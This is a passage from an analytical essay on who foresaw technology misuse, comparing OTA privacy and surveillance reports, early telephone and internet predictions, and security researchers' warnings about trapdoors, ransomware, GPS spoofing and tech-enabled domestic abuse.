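OTA's most useful observation in 1981 may have been its warning that if Congress regulated privacy one sector at a time, some companies might exploit the "gray areas between regulated sectors". European countries were passing general privacy laws, while Congress dealt with credit, banking and education separately. Data brokers did well in the gaps between sectoral laws, and 40 years later the United States still had no general privacy law. But OTA also set out the objections to a general law, including the difficulty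 of writing one that suited both a large bank and a corner drugstore. It left the choice to Congress, which continued to legislate sector by sector.

### Electronic mail: a warning that Congress used

Four years later, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined surveillance in more detail in *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985), a report requested by two congressional committees. The report is evidence that OTA did not neglect the risk of misuse. Its central finding was that the 1968 federal wiretap law covered ordinary telephone taps and hidden microphones but left newer kinds of communication exposed.

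For electronic mail, the staff worked through a message's journey and found five stages at which someone could read it:

1. in the sender's terminal or files
2. while the network carries it
3. in the recipient's electronic mailbox
4. after someone prints it
5. in the copies that the mail company keeps

At most of these stages the law offered little or no protection. Data sent between computers had none, and it was unclear whether the law protected calls on cellular phones. OTA also surveyed the federal government. Of the 142 agency components that replied, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance. Six used or planned to use systems that could monitor or intercept electronic mail, and five used or planned to use systems that could intercept cellular calls. Components reported 85 computerised record systems for investigations, with about 288 million records on 114 million people. None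 of the operators of these systems gave OTA the figures it had requested on how accurate and complete the records were.

This warning was specific about who could intercept a message, at what point, and which gap in the statute allowed it. It also came with a remedy, which was to give electronic mail the same protection as first-class post at every stage.

Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act the following year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), quoted OTA's conclusion that legal protections for electronic mail were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said OTA had documented how new forms of snooping followed advances in communications. Fred Weingarten, who managed OTA's program on communication technology, testified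 at a House hearing on the subject.

OTA deserves only part of the credit, because members of Congress had already spotted the problem themselves. Its evidence strengthened a campaign that was already under way. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont wrote to the attorney general in January 1984 to ask whether the wiretap law covered electronic mail, and the Senate Judiciary Committee treated that letter as the beginning of the legislation. A subcommittee held a hearing that September. Leahy and Mathias introduced their first bill on September 19, 1985, and OTA published its study in October. One of the requests for the study had come from the House subcommittee whose chairman introduced the matching bill.

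Congress also took only part of the advice. The act required a search warrant for messages that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but it let investigators obtain older messages without one. OTA had suggested holding video surveillance to a standard at least as strict as the one for wiretaps, but the act did not cover silent video.

### Federal files

The next study dealt with the government's own records. Agencies had begun to use computer matching, comparing two sets of files to find people who appeared in both. For example, an agency might compare a list of federal employees with a list of people who had defaulted on student loans. Agencies wanted to catch fraud and waste, but an error in either file could harm someone who did not know the files had been compared.

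*Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concluded that agencies' electronic use of personal records had "eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974". The act generally barred agencies from using information for a new purpose without the person's consent, but it exempted any "routine use". Neither Congress nor the White House budget office had defined "routine", so agencies could claim the exemption for almost any exchange of records. OTA wrote that record matching, computer networks and the use of Social Security numbers were together producing a "de facto national database" on most Americans.

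OTA found that few agencies were checking how they handled personal records. Only 3 of 37 agency components had compared the costs and benefits of a computer match before running it. Agencies had audited about 13% of their record systems for quality. They had acquired around 100,000 small computers by 1985, up from a few thousand in 1980, but only about 8% of the agencies that replied had revised their privacy guidelines to cover these machines.

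These findings mostly described existing practices that the agencies themselves had reported, so OTA deserves little credit for foresight even if later events matched them. But OTA had measured something that the budget office, which was supposed to oversee the act, had not.

OTA was also blunter than usual, writing that if Congress did nothing, it would "in effect, represent an endorsement" of the national database. In 1988 Congress passed a law on computer matching. It requires agencies to make written agreements, weigh costs against benefits, and verify a match independently before they cut off someone's payments, but it doesn't prevent them from linking their files. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share more of their unclassified records with each other to stop waste, fraud and abuse, the purpose agencies had given for matching in the 1980s.

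### The European Parliament and interception

The most dramatic match between an official assessment and later events comes from Europe. In 1998 the European Parliament's technology assessment unit published a study by Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation, a research group in Manchester. Wright wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA) routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax communications within Europe. The unit then commissioned further studies, including *Interception Capabilities 2000*, in which the investigative journalist Duncan Campbell described Echelon, a system that the United States, Britain and three allies used to sort intercepted satellite traffic. Campbell also reported that computers could not yet reliably pick out chosen words from telephone calls.

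In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk and obtained users' data from large internet companies. They also showed that its British counterpart was tapping undersea cables. The European studies had identified the main actors and the practice of mass interception. But Wright had overstated its extent by writing "all", and by 2013 the agencies were getting much of their material from fibre-optic cables and internet companies.

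The American assessors do not deserve the same credit. OTA excluded foreign intelligence from its 1985 study and left the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency out of its survey because the study was unclassified. Someone who read it before 2013 would have learned much more about the FBI and the customs service than about the NSA, which had the largest interception program. OTA did identify encryption as the only technical defence that experts thought generally effective, but noted that it was still too costly and awkward for wide use. Internet companies greatly expanded their use of encryption after Snowden's disclosures.

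The European studies are also doubtful examples of foresight by an assessment body, because they revealed a secret practice that already existed and were written by outsiders. Campbell had described Echelon in a magazine article in 1988, eleven years before the Parliament published *Interception Capabilities 2000*. The unit paid for the work and gave it official standing, which made it much harder for governments to dismiss.

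The Parliament responded by setting up a temporary committee on Echelon in July 2000, and on September 5, 2001 it passed a resolution that, among other things, urged Europeans to encrypt their email. But the Parliament had no authority over national intelligence services, and Britain, then a member state, was one of the countries doing the intercepting. The attacks on New York and Washington came six days after the resolution, and governments then wanted more interception.

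### Why some warnings led to laws

If warnings were neglected mainly because they were vague, the more specific ones should have led to more action. OTA's warnings about email and the sale of personal data seem to fit this pattern. Congress acted within a year after OTA traced the gaps in email protection stage by stage, but no general law followed for decades after OTA described the sale of personal data in general terms.

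The proposal for a data protection board does not fit the pattern. OTA raised the idea of a board to oversee the government's use of databases in a 1985 report, and returned to it in 1986 with a chapter of analysis. A bill to create one was already before Congress, and several European countries had working boards. The proposal was about as concrete as the one for electronic mail, but Congress did not adopt it.

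The two proposals had different backers. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed dozens of supporters of the electronic mail bill, including AT&T, IBM, General Electric and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that sold electronic mail wanted the law because customers might avoid a service that anyone could read. The Justice Department strongly supported the bill because it also added to the crimes for which the department could seek a wiretap. The list also included the credit bureaus Equifax and TRW and the Direct Marketing Association, whose businesses depended on personal data. Limits on collecting and selling that data could have cost them a great deal, but a law against intercepting messages had little effect on their business. The proposed board with power over federal files would have supervised the agencies and given them nothing in return.

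The grid falls between these cases. Utilities would have paid much of the cost of protecting substations, while their customers would have received most of the benefit. OTA made this point in 1990 and concluded that the government would probably have to require the work or help pay for it. Its staff correctly predicted who would resist the remedy, but they did not provide an estimate of the danger that might have helped Congress overrule the opponents.

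## The case that builders and enthusiasts saw as much

The electric utilities' own reliability council finished a major study of the grid's weak points two years before OTA published one. That example is a starting point for the case that builders foresee misuse as well as official assessors do. Builders know before other people what a technology can do, and they find out early who wants it. Their warnings of abuse are also easier to believe because they go against the builders' own interests.

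This claim can be tested against two large collections of old predictions, one about the telephone and one about the internet. Both include predictions from journalists, reformers and police as well as builders, so the test depends on who made each prediction.

### The telephone

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students searched official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing literature for statements about how the telephone would affect American life. They collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years.

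Some of the forecasters had done well and others badly. Book and Frontani (2002) report in *Forecasting the Internet* that Pool found the best predictions came from people who could analyse the technology and the market together. Such a person works out what the device can do, what it will cost and who will pay for it before asking how those customers will affect everyone else. Alexander Graham Bell reasoned this way in 1878, when most telephones were connected in pairs by private wires. In a letter to the organisers of a new telephone company, he described cables that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and later connect one city with another.

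Technical knowledge alone was a poorer guide to how people would use a technology. John Carty, an AT&T chief engineer, was right when he wrote in 1891 that wireless telephony was an interesting possibility, but he also expected a world telephone system to join "all the people of the earth into one brotherhood".

The record on crime is thin. Elon University's *1870s*, a short history of the telephone, lists among the predictions in Pool's book that it would "increase crime and aid criminals" and that it would help the police. These predictions could hardly both turn out false, since criminals and police could both use the telephone. Some forecasters went further and expected the telephone to defeat crime. Looking back in 1976, Pool noted that this forecast had come from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. The developers did not make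 that mistaken forecast, but this is not evidence that they foresaw the crimes that did occur.

Early commentators did better on privacy. According to Rayman's article on the telephone debate, they wondered whether the telephone would let salesmen into the home or help the government eavesdrop. Telemarketing and wiretapping both followed. But switchboard operators and neighbours on shared lines listened to other people's calls from the beginning, so a naive forecaster would have predicted eavesdropping too.

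Harassment is a harder test. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) reports that 10% of women questioned in the British Crime Survey had received an obscene call, as had about 15% of households polled by the telephone company New Jersey Bell. Elon's summary of the predictions in Pool's book does not mention such calls, though it may have omitted them.

The history of the telephone cannot show whether builders did better than official assessors, because Congress had no assessment body in the 1880s. The nearest equivalents were the historians, social scientists and journalists of the time, and Pool complained that they had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects. The predictions are also hard to check. Rayman reports that the historian Claude Fischer, who studied how Americans used the telephone for his book *America Calling* (1992), thought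 it impossible to prove that any of the predicted social changes had occurred.

### A database of predictions about the internet

In 2001 Lee Rainie, director of the Pew Internet & American Life Project, suggested that Elon University repeat Pool's work for the internet. Constance Book and her students gathered 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995, mainly in *Wired* magazine and the *New York Times*. They did not grade the predictions, because most were worded too loosely to measure.

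Janna Anderson, a journalism professor at Elon University, then led a much larger search with 65 undergraduates in 2003. The *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the period and eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers, magazines and websites. It also kept predictions it found by other people. For each statement, the students recorded the speaker, the date, the source and some context. Elon did not mark any of the predictions right or wrong because it considered most of them too recent to judge.

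Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* describes the categories, which consist of eight topics, most with subtopics. "Controversial Issues" includes headings for crime, fraud and terrorism, for privacy and surveillance, and for pornography. Viruses and worms come under "Communication", and hackers under "Community/Culture". The team adjusted the headings to fit the statements it had found, so people were evidently discussing all these dangers before 1996.

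The guide gives no totals for the headings. A total for crime would be too low, because the Elon University team filed each statement under only one heading. For example, it filed Bill Gates's remark that the network "could be susceptible to assault" under infrastructure and a police instructor's fear of "crypto-criminals" under encryption.

Book and Frontani, whose collection is smaller, wrote that "little was predicted in the area of security or privacy". Their appendix lists two predictions under privacy, five under security and four under spam, a total of 11 out of 244, or about 4.5%. That share is approximate because the appendix prints some entries twice and puts a few predictions of misuse under other headings.

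Even 4.5% overstates how many people independently foresaw trouble, because all four spam entries come from one *New York Times* article of May 11, 1994. A month earlier, two lawyers had infuriated users by posting an advertisement for immigration services to thousands of online discussion groups. Predicting more spam by then only meant expecting more of what had already happened. The bolder predictions in the article were wrong. Tony Rutkowski, executive director of the Internet Society, said that if spamming became widespread "it will destroy the Network". Spam later made up most of the world's email for years, but the network survived because mail companies learned to filter it.

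### Who warned of what

Many of the plainest warnings about crime came from the police. William Tafoya, an FBI agent, told *U.S. News & World Report* in January 1995 that the "bad guys" would soon "outstrip our ability to keep up with them". Elon University recorded his remark in its database of predictions. In the same article, the journalist Vic Sussman listed the crimes that most worried the authorities, which the Elon University entry gives as white-collar crime, theft, stolen telephone services, smuggling, terrorism and child pornography. The fear of crypto-criminals also came from this article, so one reporter's visit to police trainers produced at least three entries in the database.

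Researchers gave more specific warnings. In a 1994 article quoted by Elon University, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning suggested that burglars might break into a computer and download "digital cash", which hardly existed then. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

Enthusiasts also made some good predictions. William Mitchell, the dean of architecture at MIT, predicted in his book *City of Bits* that "telethugs will reach out and punch someone" and that pimps would sell sex over the network. Elon University preserves his reasoning that the telephone had already turned the brothel into the call-girl business. Mitchell analyzed vice the way Pool analyzed markets, treating the criminal as one more customer and considering what the new device would do for the business.

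Jim Warren, who had founded one of the first big personal computer fairs, objected in 1994 to a law requiring telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap. In a passage collected by Elon University, he asked how many "hick sheriffs or local party bosses or nosy night staff" would turn the equipment on lovers, business competitors and political opponents. In 2024, American investigators found that hackers working for China had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for lawful wiretaps. The hackers had also targeted people in both presidential campaigns. Warren correctly predicted the weak point and one kind of victim, but he expected insiders to commit the abuse.

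Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wrote in *Wired* in 1993 that we would "no longer trust our eyes when observing video-mediated reality". This fairly describes the problem deepfakes began to cause about 25 years later. Saffo expected people to rely on text instead, which looks less wise now that software can produce text as convincing as its fake faces.

The enthusiasts were weakest on exploitative uses, because they often predicted exactly what companies would do but did not see it as a harm. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, wrote that the Net would include "all the cash register data in the world". OTA had described the same records in 1981 as part of a "glass house society". An industry expert warned that the internet might not develop further "without careful measurement of its users". A third forecast estimated that placing everyone's medical records online would save $15 billion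 a year, with access for anyone who had "the right pass codes". In 2024 criminals who had obtained a password broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, and stole records on about 190 million people.

The enthusiasts deserve credit here for forecasting the technology, but not for warning about it. Kelly foresaw the use as well as OTA did and gave a broader picture, but a legislator who read Kelly would have learned only that something exciting was coming. OTA explained who might lose by it and which laws failed to protect them.

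They were also too optimistic about power. Peter Huber, a lawyer and technology consultant, wrote in 1995 that Orwell's world of computer and communications monopolies "will not be seen again in our lifetime". But in 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In *Imagining the Internet*, Anderson (2005) found that most commentators in the early 1990s favoured the new networks, though even supporters saw faults. She cites the business scholar Steven Schnaars, who blamed bad technology forecasts partly on forecasters who were "personally smitten with the technology".

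### Timothy May and the case for expecting crime anyway

Some enthusiasts predicted serious crime and promoted the technology regardless. The clearest case is Timothy May, a former Intel physicist and self-described "techno-anarchist", according to the biography in Elon University's database. In 1988 he circulated a one-page text, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which predicted that encryption would soon let people communicate and trade without ever learning each other's names.

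May reasoned from what the mathematics made possible. Encryption hides what a message says. Passing the message through a chain of computers that conceal its origin prevents anyone from telling who sent it, and untraceable digital money prevents anyone from following the payment. Police who cannot identify the buyer or the seller cannot stop the sale, whatever is being sold. May expected governments to resist such a system by citing national security and the system's use by drug dealers and tax evaders, and he conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid". He added that the system would make possible "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion".

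| What May named in 1988 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealing | Silk Road, an anonymous online market, sold drugs for bitcoin from 2011 to 2013, and others replaced it | Right |
| Trade in stolen material | Criminals sell stolen card numbers and personal records on similar markets | Right |
| Extortion | Ransomware gangs demand payment in cryptocurrency | Right, but with no detail |
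| Trade in national secrets | Leakers have used encryption to pass on secrets, mostly to publish them rather than sell them | Partly right |
| Assassination markets | Websites have advertised killings, but the best known were frauds that took the money and killed nobody | Mostly wrong |

This result is better than it looks beside Project 2020's 84%. Hardly anyone could buy anything anonymously over a network in 1988, so May could not have copied his list from that year's crime reports. He also named extortion, which Project 2020, written by police and security companies, left out 25 years later. But he gave no dates or amounts, and police who acted on the manifesto in 1990 would have been two decades early for most of it. Silk Road, for example, opened 23 years after he wrote.

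May did not want anyone to act on it in that way. In *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long FAQ for the Cypherpunks, a privacy activist group he had helped found, he defended free speech and privacy even if "some criminals cannot be caught". In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, he described the result as a world in which individuals would be free to make any economic arrangements they consented to. The weak point in his case is that victims of extortion do not consent.

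Police instructors feared much the same thing in 1995 and drew the opposite conclusion. They and May disagreed about how much crime to accept for the sake of privacy, and a better forecast would not have resolved that. But May wrote his list seven years before the magazine article about crypto-criminals, which counts in the enthusiasts' favour.

### Naming a danger and acting on it

A collection of quotations cannot show how much a danger mattered to the person who mentioned it. For example, Gates wrote in *The Road Ahead* (1995) that the network could be vulnerable to attack and would need more backup systems as it grew more important. In a passage in Elon University's crime category, he also suggested that surveillance which then looked like "digital Big Brother" might become normal if people feared terrorists and criminals enough. Both remarks hold up well, but it was January 2002, more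 than six years after the book came out, before Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. By then the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through flaws in the company's server software.

Elon's selection of material makes this harder to judge. The students looked for people who were already well known, in publications that tended to print striking remarks. Elon acknowledges that Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because they wrote books of predictions. One student used their own judgement to sort speakers into groups such as "Entrepreneur/Business Leader" and "Futurist/Consultant", and one other person checked the results. Book had tried to separate engineers, academics, industry experts and journalists in her smaller study, but gave up because so many people belonged to more than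 one group. Any claim that promoters foresaw a particular share of internet crime would depend on those labels.

It also matters whether anyone asked builders and enthusiasts about misuse. In September 2004 the Pew project asked technology experts whether they agreed with a set of ready-made predictions. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* says that 1,286 people answered, about half of them internet pioneers who had been online before 1993. InternetNews' *Internet Elite Look Ahead* reported that 66% expected "at least one devastating attack" on American information networks or the power grid within ten years. Respondents also predicted more surveillance by governments and businesses.

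Agreeing with a prepared statement takes less foresight than thinking of it, so the 66% cannot be compared directly with the 4.5% in Book's collection. It does suggest that many builders who had said little in public about attacks would predict them when prompted. But they overestimated the scale. By the end of 2014 gunmen had damaged the Metcalf substation and thieves had stolen data from many large companies, but no attack had devastated the country's networks or its grid. Some respondents predicted more modestly, and correctly, that serious attacks would become a regular part of life (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005, *The Future of the Internet*).

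The experts did worse when the threat came from companies like their own. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reports that 51% of participants in a later round, held in 2011, expected technology firms to protect users from government interference by 2020. In 2013, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was obtaining users' data from several of the largest firms. A bare majority in a self-selected group is weak evidence of naivety, but it fits the earlier pattern, in which enthusiasts found it easier to imagine an outside attacker than a harmful use of their own business.

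### What AI researchers write about their own work

AI research offers a more direct test, because researchers publish thousands of papers on systems they have just built. They rarely discuss harm unprompted. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for negative effects, so at most 1% discussed deliberate misuse.

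In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of "broader impact" with every paper, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Researchers could name dangers when required to, and recurring subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements varied a good deal in how specific and how certain they were. The study sorted them by theme, so it is better evidence of the range of worries than of how often researchers thought about criminals. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

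Interviews with 20 computer science researchers help explain the silence. Do, Pang and colleagues, in *"That's Important, but..."* (2023), found that most considered the unintended consequences of their work important, but few made a practice of thinking about them. The researchers had no set method for doing so, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

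## The case that security testers and victims' advocates see misuse first

Security testers earn fees or a reputation by finding ways to abuse what others have built, so their field rewards a habit that most of those AI researchers lacked. Victims' advocates, such as the staff of domestic-violence shelters, often hear of an offence before the police have a name for it. The case for both groups is that people foresee misuse by taking the attacker's or the victim's place, and that it matters little whether they work for a government, a company or a charity.

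### The security mindset

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the security testers' half of this case in his essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). He recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in with an address, to which the company would post the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to".

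Schneier's other examples are similar. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique code that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. A student in a security course at the University of Washington noticed that a car dealer returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. She worked out how a thief could use the same procedure, while most customers would have been pleased with it.

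Schneier argued that this way of thinking does not come naturally to engineers, whose job is to make things work. He thought it was much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. If he was right, a panel that Congress or a computer company chose for technical expertise could easily miss misuse.

Some of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another answered that engineers mostly plan for failures with no intelligence behind them, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while a security professional plans for someone deliberately exploiting the system.

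Schneier's anecdotes don't establish that people with this mindset forecast better than anyone else. The mindset also has a drawback, which is that it flags real flaws that never become crime problems, as with the ant farm. Warnings with a known date are better evidence, and three technical ones are old enough to check.

### Hidden flaws in trusted software

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It hired the consultant James P. Anderson, who assembled a panel from universities, companies and the National Security Agency. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) concluded that commercial systems could not withstand a hostile user. Their designers had "never considered other than a benign environment" and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for commercial customers. The panel also warned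 that someone might have planted trapdoors, or hidden entry points, in any operating system the Air Force had not written itself.

Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, then tested the idea on Multics, which was probably the most secure commercial operating system of the time. Its maker, Honeywell, had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve it because the company considered it secure enough. *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) was meant to show that it was not. The officers planted a trapdoor in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT and waited to see whether anyone would catch it. The trapdoor was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. According to the officers' *Thirty Years Later* (2002), nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd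 error.

Karger and Schell expected planted software to become the favourite method of professional attackers, first foreign spies and later commercial criminals. They wrote that an attacker could insert it at several points, including during development and distribution. They also suggested corrupting the compiler, the program that turns source code into software a machine can run. A corrupted compiler could add a hidden flaw to whatever it built, including the next version of itself, so recompiling from clean source code would not remove the flaw. Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in 1984, crediting the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

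A naive forecaster working from the crime reports of 1974 would not have thought of any of this. It also took decades to matter. In 2002 intruders replaced OpenSSH, a widely used program, with a tampered copy on its official download site. In August 2009 antivirus companies reported Induc, a virus that infected a compiler and, through it, every program the compiler produced. Wanner (2009) noted in *Interesting malware...affecting the Delphi Compiler* that the virus did nothing except spread itself. In 2015 developers who used XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, unknowingly put its code into their iPhone apps. Apple told eWeek that it had no information that anyone had used the code for anything malicious.

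The 2020 attack on SolarWinds is a much better fit for the warning Karger and Schell gave 46 years earlier, because the attacker, method and victim all match. SolarWinds, a Texas company, made software that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO. From February 2020 the intruders hid code in a file that SolarWinds then sent out with its updates. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* gives the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.

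Criminals now do the same thing routinely. In September 2025 a self-copying program spread through npm, the largest public library of JavaScript code, by stealing developers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their work. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) examines more than 400 incidents of this general kind from the first seven months of 2026. Malik works for a company that sells protection against such incidents, so the definition of an incident may be broad.

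Karger and Schell reviewed their own predictions in 2002 and wrote that they had "unfortunately all come true". Their grading was generous, like Project 2020's. As evidence of malicious developers they cited hidden jokes in commercial software, and as evidence of tampering during distribution they cited emails offering bogus updates, which usually come from strangers rather than the supplier. SolarWinds, 18 years later, would have met a much stricter standard. Their most famous prediction, which concerned the compiler, took up only "a few lines" of the 1974 report, according to Multicians, a website about the history of Multics.

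The warning had some effect. Honeywell added security features to Multics and shipped them to every customer, and the system earned a high government rating in 1985. But in August 1976 the Air Force ended its computer security work, which Karger and Schell considered cheap and successful.

Neglect may not fully explain why these problems persist. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), in a passage quoted by the Linux news site LWN, the programmer Russ Cox argues that problems the Air Force anticipated in 1974 are still here because they are "fundamental and have no easy answers". One of his examples is a trapdoor in xz, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. Someone planted it after spending more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that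 his computer used slightly too much processing power when strangers tried to log in.

### Extortion by encryption

In 1989 someone mailed thousands of floppy disks presented as a tool for assessing the user's risk of catching AIDS. The program on them scrambled the names of the victim's files and demanded a fee to restore them. The scheme failed technically because the program contained the key, so an expert could find it.

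Adam Young, a former hacker at Columbia University, and Moti Yung, a cryptographer at IBM, wondered what a competent extortionist would do. Their answer, in *Cryptovirology* (1996), was public-key encryption, in which one key locks a message and a different key unlocks it. A hostile program that carries only the locking key can scramble a victim's files. Even a victim who takes the program apart and understands every line cannot recover the files without a backup or the unlocking key, which only the attacker has and can sell.

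Young and Yung wrote a working example, which they kept contained, and recommended frequent backups, better virus detection and closer control over which programs could use encryption. Backups are still standard advice, but restricting encryption is far less practical now that almost every phone and web browser encrypts data all the time.

In 2006 a program called Gpcode used public keys for extortion, but its first keys were weak enough for researchers to break. CryptoLocker turned the method into a large business in 2013. In May 2017, 21 years after the paper, WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

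A naive forecaster in 1996 could have predicted more extortion by software, since someone had already tried it with the AIDS disks. Timothy May had named extortion in 1988 without saying how it would work. Young and Yung deserve credit for identifying what the AIDS disks lacked and showing that a criminal could supply it. They also wrote that such programs could leak confidential information as well as block access to it. From late 2019, ransomware gangs regularly threatened to publish stolen files.

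Few people acted on the warning. In *The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017), Young and Yung recall that some listeners thought a criminal would gain no more from the attack than from deleting the victim's hard drive, while others insisted no victim would pay. A reviewer thought their 2004 book was of "little practical use" to people who studied hostile software. Young and Yung also complained that security companies were reluctant to describe the attack in detail. This is their own account of being ignored, but it fits the fact that Project 2020 omitted ransomware in 2013, the year CryptoLocker appeared.

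The sceptics do not seem to have used their better argument, that collecting a ransom from thousands of strangers was difficult and risky in 1996. It stayed that way until criminals could ask for bitcoin, which launched in 2009. Young and Yung had electronic money in mind, but they could not learn from testing the software when criminals would have a convenient form of it.

### Jamming and spoofing GPS

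Signals from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so someone with a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make a receiver calculate a false position (spoofing).

In May 1998 a presidential directive required the Department of Transportation to study how a GPS failure would affect American transport. The department's Volpe Center released the study on September 10, 2001, after government security concerns had delayed it for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001). The Volpe staff found that GPS was vulnerable to both accidental and deliberate disruption and recommended backup systems.

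This was the least surprising of the three warnings. Armies had jammed radio signals for most of a century, and a Russian company had displayed a GPS jammer at the Moscow air show in 1997. The study was more useful for identifying which kinds of transport a loss of the GPS signal would disrupt.

South Korea accused North Korea of jamming GPS in 2010, nine years after the study. In 2013 American regulators fined a New Jersey driver almost $32,000 for using a jammer that had disrupted equipment at Newark airport. He had bought it to stop his employer from tracking his truck. In June 2017 more than 20 ships in the Black Sea received false positions that placed them at an airport. Interference then grew quickly around war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of people who run international flights, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August.

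| Warning | First stated | First close match | First large-scale case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws in trusted software | 1972–74 | OpenSSH, 2002 (28 years after 1974) | SolarWinds, 2020 (46 years) |
| Extortion by encryption | 1996 | Gpcode, 2006 (10 years) | CryptoLocker, 2013 (17 years) |
| Jamming and spoofing of GPS | 2001 | Jamming in South Korea, 2010 (9 years) | Spoofing of airliners, 2024 (23 years) |

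None of the three included a date, which is a serious omission when the gaps are this long. An official who bought protection in the first year would have paid for it for a decade or more before anything happened.

The response to the GPS study illustrates the problem. In March 2002 Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta announced a plan to protect the system, and his department accepted all of the study's recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Transportation pledges to secure Global Positioning System* (2002). The plan, as posted by the rail union BLET, included deciding whether the country still needed Loran-C, an older navigation system that used powerful ground transmitters. The Coast Guard switched off Loran-C in 2010 to save money. In 2018 Congress ordered a new ground-based backup for GPS timing by the end of 2020, provided that it was funded, but the deadline passed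 without one.

### Location trackers and connected homes

The National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American coalition of support organisations, started a project on technology and abuse in 2000. Two years later, police in Kenosha, Wisconsin, arrested a man who had hidden a GPS tracker in his former girlfriend's car. *A High-Tech Twist on Abuse* (2005), by Cynthia Southworth and colleagues at the network, described how abusers used trackers, phones and spyware to follow their partners.

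The advocates' warning about GPS trackers came after the first known cases, unlike the technical warnings. They recognised that a few strange police cases fit a pattern they already knew, in which one partner controls where the other goes and whom they see. GPS tracking was rare at the time. In a 2006 federal survey of stalking victims, about 1 in 13 reported electronic monitoring, and GPS accounted for about a tenth of those, or under 1% of all victims. A committee that ranked dangers by the number of people affected would have ranked trackers well below unwanted phone calls.

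Warnings about connected homes became prominent in 2018. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders, who described air conditioners that switched themselves off and door codes that changed every day. Usually one partner had installed the equipment and kept the passwords, sometimes after moving out. Researchers led by Leonie Tanczer at University College London began studying the problem that year and produced guidance for support services.

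In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues explained why security testers had paid so little attention to such abuse. Freed's team spoke to 89 survivors and professionals in New York City. Many of the abusers had no technical skill. They knew the victim's password, owned the family's phone account or had set up the device themselves, and then used the ordinary menus. The paper called such a person a "UI-bound adversary", an attacker who does only what the interface allows. A tester who looks for ways to break in will find nothing wrong, because the abuser is an authorised user.

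Apple's AirTag is a good test of whether designers had learned this. Apple began selling the coin-sized tracker for $29 on April 30, 2021. An AirTag reports its position through other people's Apple devices, of which there were nearly a billion. Apple had anticipated stalking, so an iPhone would warn its owner if someone else's AirTag was travelling with them, and an AirTag separated from its owner for three days would make a noise. Tile, which had sold trackers since 2013, had no comparable protection.

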